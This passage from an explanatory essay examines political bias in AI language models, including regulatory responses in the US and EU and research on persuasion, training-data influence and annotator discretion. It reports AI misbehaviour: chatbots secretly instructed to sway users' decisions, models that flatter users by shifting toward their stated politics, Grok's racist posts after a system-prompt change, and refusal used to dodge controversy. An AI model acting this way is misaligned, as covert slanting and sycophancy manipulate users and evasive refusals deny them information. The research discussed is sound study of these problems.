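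The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. An industry coalition objected that contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

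But the GSA kept the government's power to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which depends on the same undefined idea. The government may also suspend a model's use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label whatever they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, though still some.

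On 20 October, the day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that they must comply with the White House directives. Harper reports that the Pentagon's memo includes templates for contracts and for the documents vendors must submit. The Pentagon thus kept the "Unbiased AI Principles" just as the GSA was removing most mentions of them.

Six weeks later, Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular, progressive views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Speaking at Samford University in Alabama, he called such bias a threat to free speech, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*. Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance had possibly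 exempted "the one guy who’s been caught doing it", apparently Elon Musk.

Vance has some evidence for his claim. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. But users' perceptions can't show that developers slanted the models on purpose, which is what Vance alleged and what the executive order forbids.

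China is more open than the United States about the politics of its AI rules. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so officials don't have to define neutrality. American officials have to decide what counts as an ideological dogma, and their administration has already named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

### Milton and the EU AI Act

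Before any of the American rules existed, Buyl and colleagues warned that because neutrality is ill-defined, attempts to enforce it are open to political abuse and can restrict freedom of speech and information. They suggested that regulators make developers disclose design choices that could affect a model's ideology, and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They also thought governments might want to support home-grown models that reflect local views, particularly for languages with little training text.

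De Bie (2026), in *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, compares the regulation of models to the licensing of books. In 1643, the English Parliament banned printing or selling books without prior approval. John Milton argued against the order a year later in *Areopagitica*, saying that banned ideas would spread anyway by word of mouth and underground channels, and that a government monopoly is incompatible with the search for truth. De Bie adds that freedom of expression means little if other people aren't allowed to hear what someone says. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights accordingly protects freedom of information as well.

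De Bie mainly criticizes the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the largest models to identify and reduce "systemic risks". He calls this term a "convenient catch-all" that would let the European Commission steer what the public reads. He describes the result as a "far-reaching licensing regime" with prior control of models.

De Bie is largely right that the term is broad. Article 3 of the Act includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and a recital gives the spread of false content as an example. An official who wanted to pressure a developer over political answers could cite that language. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. Fundamental rights also include the freedom of information that De Bie wants to protect, so a model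 that systematically hid lawful opinions could itself count as a risk.

"Licensing" is a poor description, however, because providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, whereas Milton's printers needed permission before they could print. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their own models and to assess and mitigate the risks. Providers also have to notify the Commission that they have such a model, and the Commission can later fine them or require them to restrict or withdraw it.

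Anthropic's September system card gives some idea of how this works in practice. The company wrote its own framework for complying with the Act's code of practice and hires outside evaluators under it. The card includes an assessment of whether the model could run covert influence campaigns, which is related to a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Political even-handedness is reported separately, alongside other tests of bias. This is quite different from a censor reading each answer. De Bie's concern is still reasonable in a weaker form, because a company that faces large fines under a vague definition may make its model avoid controversial subjects without being told to.

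### Is a free market in models enough?

De Bie would instead regulate the market more strictly and the models less. He told Dolan that journalism "is not and cannot be value-neutral", and that liberal democracies dealt with this by protecting press freedom. He would like a similar "freedom of AI", along with rules against monopolies and oligopolies. His essay asks whether developers should have maximum freedom within existing law while governments break up dominant firms, as they have done with some success in the media.

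The press freedom analogy is a good argument against official approval of content, but democracies haven't relied on press freedom alone. Some governments required balance where a few organisations controlled the channels. From 1949 to 1987, the US fairness doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 partly because frequencies were scarce. Britain still requires broadcasters to report news with due impartiality. If a few companies supply most AI answers, broadcasting may be the closer comparison. But critics of the fairness doctrine argued that it led stations to avoid controversy altogether. A model could likewise satisfy a balance rule by refusing to answer, so it helps that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model.

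A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, so rivals can respond to it, whereas critics may never see the answer a chatbot gives to one person. This matters for De Bie's argument because competition would do less to correct a slanted chatbot than a slanted newspaper, unless outsiders regularly test what the models write.

More companies might not bring many more viewpoints, either. Barmettler's models came from five countries but clustered together on Swiss politics, so another ten companies might add very little variety on a subject such as the minimum wage. Preventing monopolies is worthwhile for other reasons, and it keeps any one company's slant from reaching everybody, but it can't guarantee the ideological diversity that De Bie and Buyl want from it.

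Disclosing design choices, such as which texts a company used for training, doesn't reveal how a model will describe a politician, which is why the Ghent team had to collect the models' descriptions. A disclosure rule would be more useful if it also required companies to publish test results and the prompts they used, so that outsiders could rerun the tests.

Competition helps least where users have no choice of model. Someone who asks a tax office's chatbot about a deduction, for example, can't choose which model answers. The agency chose it, and has a duty to treat citizens equally whatever their politics. De Bie mentions American procurement as an example of governments trying to control what AI can say, but an enforceable standard of fairness makes the most sense in public services.

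Such a standard could be much narrower than neutrality. One complaint in Trump's order is that a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races. A test with matched requests would catch this without anyone having to define an ideological dogma first. A Democratic and a Republican administration could run the same test and get roughly the same result, which is unlikely if they test for "unsolicited ideological content".

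A government could still fill the test with requests that reflect its own grievances. Publishing the requests in advance and letting the opposition add some would make this easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it. The standard would also miss most of what De Bie and Buyl found, because an open question such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" has no matching request to compare it with. A regulator probably can't require more than disclosure for this kind of slant without deciding which facts about Snowden matter.

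## What does it mean for people who use one model, and for developers?

De Bie told Dolan that choosing an LLM also means choosing "a particular ideological lens". In the Ghent study, Buyl and colleagues advise people choosing a model for political, legal, cultural or journalistic work to weigh its stance alongside its cost, energy use and factual accuracy. They expect the choice to matter less in engineering and the empirical sciences.

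A newspaper could follow this advice by asking each model it is considering to describe the same fifty politicians, then having editors with different politics compare the descriptions. It would have to repeat this after every major update. Someone using a chatbot on their phone can't easily do this, but Buyl and colleagues think a public dashboard of models' positions would help.

De Bie and Buyl also worry that one or a few models dominating in a country or language could shift the "ideological center of gravity" of all the text available there, even if no single answer changes anybody's mind.

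### How much do models change people's opinions?

The experiment closest to De Bie's concern about small effects on a large scale used a model with no instructions to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o.

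Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the team scored those views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Participants who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who had read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the team had GPT-4o frame the events in a liberal way, the average was 3.67.

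A tenth of a point is a small effect, as De Bie expected, and the result is somewhat fragile. When the team looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. The team also measured GPT-4o's effect on readers only relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own.

Deliberately biased models can have larger effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Each participant played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise the budget after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by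 an average of 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were not influenced any less than those who didn't.

A model can also influence people as they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant's biased autocomplete suggestions moved users' attitudes towards the suggested views. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the researchers chose the bias, as Fisher and colleagues did in their experiments, so the results show that a slanted model could influence people's attitudes, but not whether an ordinary one does.

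*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a large experiment by Hackenburg and others in which language models changed people's opinions, and some of those changes lasted for weeks. Models were most persuasive when prompted to pack their answers with information, and were sometimes less accurate when they were more persuasive.

To find out whether the choice of model matters, researchers need to compare ordinary models directly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did this with 4,088 Americans and six models, including Gemini and Grok, which were far apart in the Ghent study. Three quarters of the participants talked to a model about policy proposals, and the rest about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings of US political proposals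 moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is probably because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

The six models had very similar effects, with no significant overall difference between them. This counts against the idea that each model is a different lens, but doesn't refute it. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the test could easily have missed small differences. Half of the 12 topics were about chatbots themselves, and the team left out immigration because the available comparison data were out of date. So far, the evidence that LLMs influence opinions is stronger than the evidence that switching between leading models changes that influence.

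### What models do to the balance of published text

Even a model that persuades nobody directly could change what other people read. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version for each writer to edit. Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

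About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI help, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8), and their paragraphs seemed more alike on most of the 29 qualities that readers rated. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions, and the average effect size was almost identical across models. Text could therefore become more uniform even if several companies share the market. But these results concern how strongly people seem to hold their opinions, rather than the shift in ideology that Buyl and colleagues fear.

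*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles usually had less political slant than the originals. However, the summaries toned down pro-Republican articles more often than anti-Republican ones, and only 22.6% of 4,203 anti-Republican articles got a more neutral summary. Even if every summary were more balanced than its source, the summaries as a whole could still be less favourable to Republicans than the articles were.

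### Models that adapt to the user

The Ghent team's prompts contained no information about the user. A model's answers may change when it knows the user's politics, according to *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026). Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models on controversial issues under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user.

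When the models had no information about the user, 20 of the 21 were to the left of the scale's midpoint, some only just, and Grok 4.1 was to the right. When the researchers stated the user's politics, all 21 models shifted towards the user's position. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most. Model size did not explain these differences. The shifts were larger on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions.

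Two people who choose the same model may get answers with different ideological slants, particularly if the chatbot remembers their earlier conversations. This makes it harder to follow De Bie's advice to choose a model by its stance, because a test that includes no information about the user only measures the model's default stance. A better test would also measure how much that stance changes when the model has information about the user.

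Zanoni Dias, one of the Campinas researchers, compares the likely result to a social media feed that only shows people what they already agree with, but his team measured the models' answers, not their effect on users. Hewitt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing their results with Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material and discuss it in small groups. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed after those discussions but not after conversations with LLMs. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to agree with users may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

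Consulting several models helps only where the models differ. If someone picked three of the 21 models in the Brazilian test at random, all three would start left of the midpoint six times out of seven. The person could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when it might come from similar training. On Chinese dissidents, by contrast, the Ghent results suggest that comparing a Chinese model with an American one would be informative.

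Dias recommends asking a model for the arguments on both sides. This is easy and counters the model's tendency to agree with the user, but the model still determines which arguments to include. For anything important, it makes sense to read what people on each side have written themselves.

### Where a model's stance comes from

Developers have only partial control over a model's ideological stance, because a stance can enter through the training text before anyone at the company has made a political decision. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in July, showed how governments that control their media can influence models this way.

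Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They report that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their developers had trained them on similar material.

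To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese prompts about politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers then compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know which language each answer was originally in rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

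Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal explanation plausible. Waight and colleagues call the process "institutional influence". It helps explain why the language of a prompt matters so much. It also means that an American company can unintentionally produce a model that favours Beijing when prompted in Chinese.

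A developer could filter out state media, but someone would have to decide which outlets count, and public broadcasters would make that decision political. Later training still matters, since Bladon and Bent traced geopolitical bias mainly to that stage. Governments can intervene there too. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so some of a Chinese model's stance may be the state's choice rather than the company's.

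Human feedback is another source. In the standard method, people called annotators compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators' instructions can be very loose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that in early work it largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

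Some developers also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. In Anthropic's early version, the model applied one principle at a time, drawn from a list, so the method didn't specify what to do when two principles conflicted.

The system prompt is the easiest place to change a model's stance, because a company can edit it without retraining the model. Shu and colleagues recount that Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after xAI changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims. Subtler changes may be harder to notice. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the companies can see little of how developers choose such settings or how often they change them.

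### Who decides which answer is better?

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, which Buyl wrote without De Bie, examines alignment discretion, the latitude left to whoever decides which of two answers is better when the stated principles don't settle it. It compares this to the discretion of judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases they don't clearly cover. But judges usually have to give reasons and higher courts can correct them, while an annotator just picks an answer, and training can spread that choice across millions of conversations.

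In the paper's example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. One possible answer tells the user to see a doctor at once because the cause could be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another says to see a doctor, who will quickly make the user feel better. An annotator has to decide whether the first answer's greater candour matters more than the second's greater reassurance.

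For each principle, let the score be +1 if the first answer follows it better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. There are then three possibilities:

- **Consensus:** at least one score isn't 0, and all the scores that aren't 0 have the same sign.
- **Conflict:** at least one score is +1 and at least one is −1.
- **Indifference:** every score is 0.

The table compares the frightening answer with three alternatives, the last two of which are additions to the paper's example.

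| Alternative answer | Accuracy | Referral | Anxiety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor, who will quickly make you feel better" | +1 | 0 | −1 | Conflict |
| The same list of illnesses, without the advice to see a doctor | 0 | +1 | 0 | Consensus |
| The same answer with slightly different wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

When principles conflict, the annotator's choice decides which one takes priority. If the principles favor neither answer, they give the annotator no guidance. The annotator has no room for discretion only when the principles agree on an answer, so Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to pick the other one.

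They measured how often each case occurs in two public datasets of human choices: the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). They used 21 principles from an earlier project that had collected rules for chatbots from the public, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. When the principles agreed on an answer, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's.

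"Arbitrary" may be too harsh. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, so some may have followed a sensible principle that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs, in which case the human was right and the consensus was wrong. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that test mostly compared GPT-4o's judgments with its own. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the problem with using GPT-4o as the judge.

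They also worked out which principles tended to take priority when they conflicted. In Anthropic's data, the human annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to free speech and helpfulness, partly because the data was meant to make models less harmful. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. GPT-4o ordered about 35% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 about 53%.

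It is reasonable to infer that annotators' discretion gives models an ideology, because some of the principles are political, but the data concern only safety and don't show this. "Respect human rights" and "respect non-Western views" could easily favour different answers about the Hong Kong protests, and whoever chose between them would be taking a side. Developers could check this by recording where their principles conflict on political questions and how annotators resolve the conflicts. Buyl and colleagues recommend publishing such measurements with each model and dataset.

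### Models with an adjustable stance

In the Ghent study, Buyl and colleagues instead want developers to build models that anyone can "easily and transparently" align with a chosen outlook, even after release. Users would then know their model's ideological position, and developers wouldn't have to find one default that suited everybody.

Preserving a writer's stance may be technically harder than it sounds. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling the models to preserve it, but this did not significantly reduce their tendency to make people seem more extreme. Generating several versions and selecting the one closest to the writer's stance cut the distortion by 54.6%. However, writers then preferred the AI's text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, which gives companies little reason to adopt the method.

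Telling users about a model's stance has mixed effects. Warnings about distortion did not make Röttger's writers edit more or change which version they preferred. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT argued for views that most academic economists share. It was less persuasive when participants had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Telling users about a model's stance can therefore protect them from a slanted model, but can also lead them to dismiss good information.

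The main objection to adjustable models is Stray's worry about filter bubbles. People could choose a setting that agrees with them and leave it there, which would entrench their existing views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which agreeable chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred them. Companies that compete for users therefore have an incentive to offer agreeable chatbots.

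But the Brazilian results suggest that models already adapt to users' politics without being asked. A visible setting would at least let people see this, and they could use it to read the other side's case. The same paper cites preliminary evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, and that hearing them this way can reduce hostility towards the other group. Developers could encourage people to explore opposing views by showing answers from two outlooks side by side, and by not changing the setting just because a user mentions how they vote.
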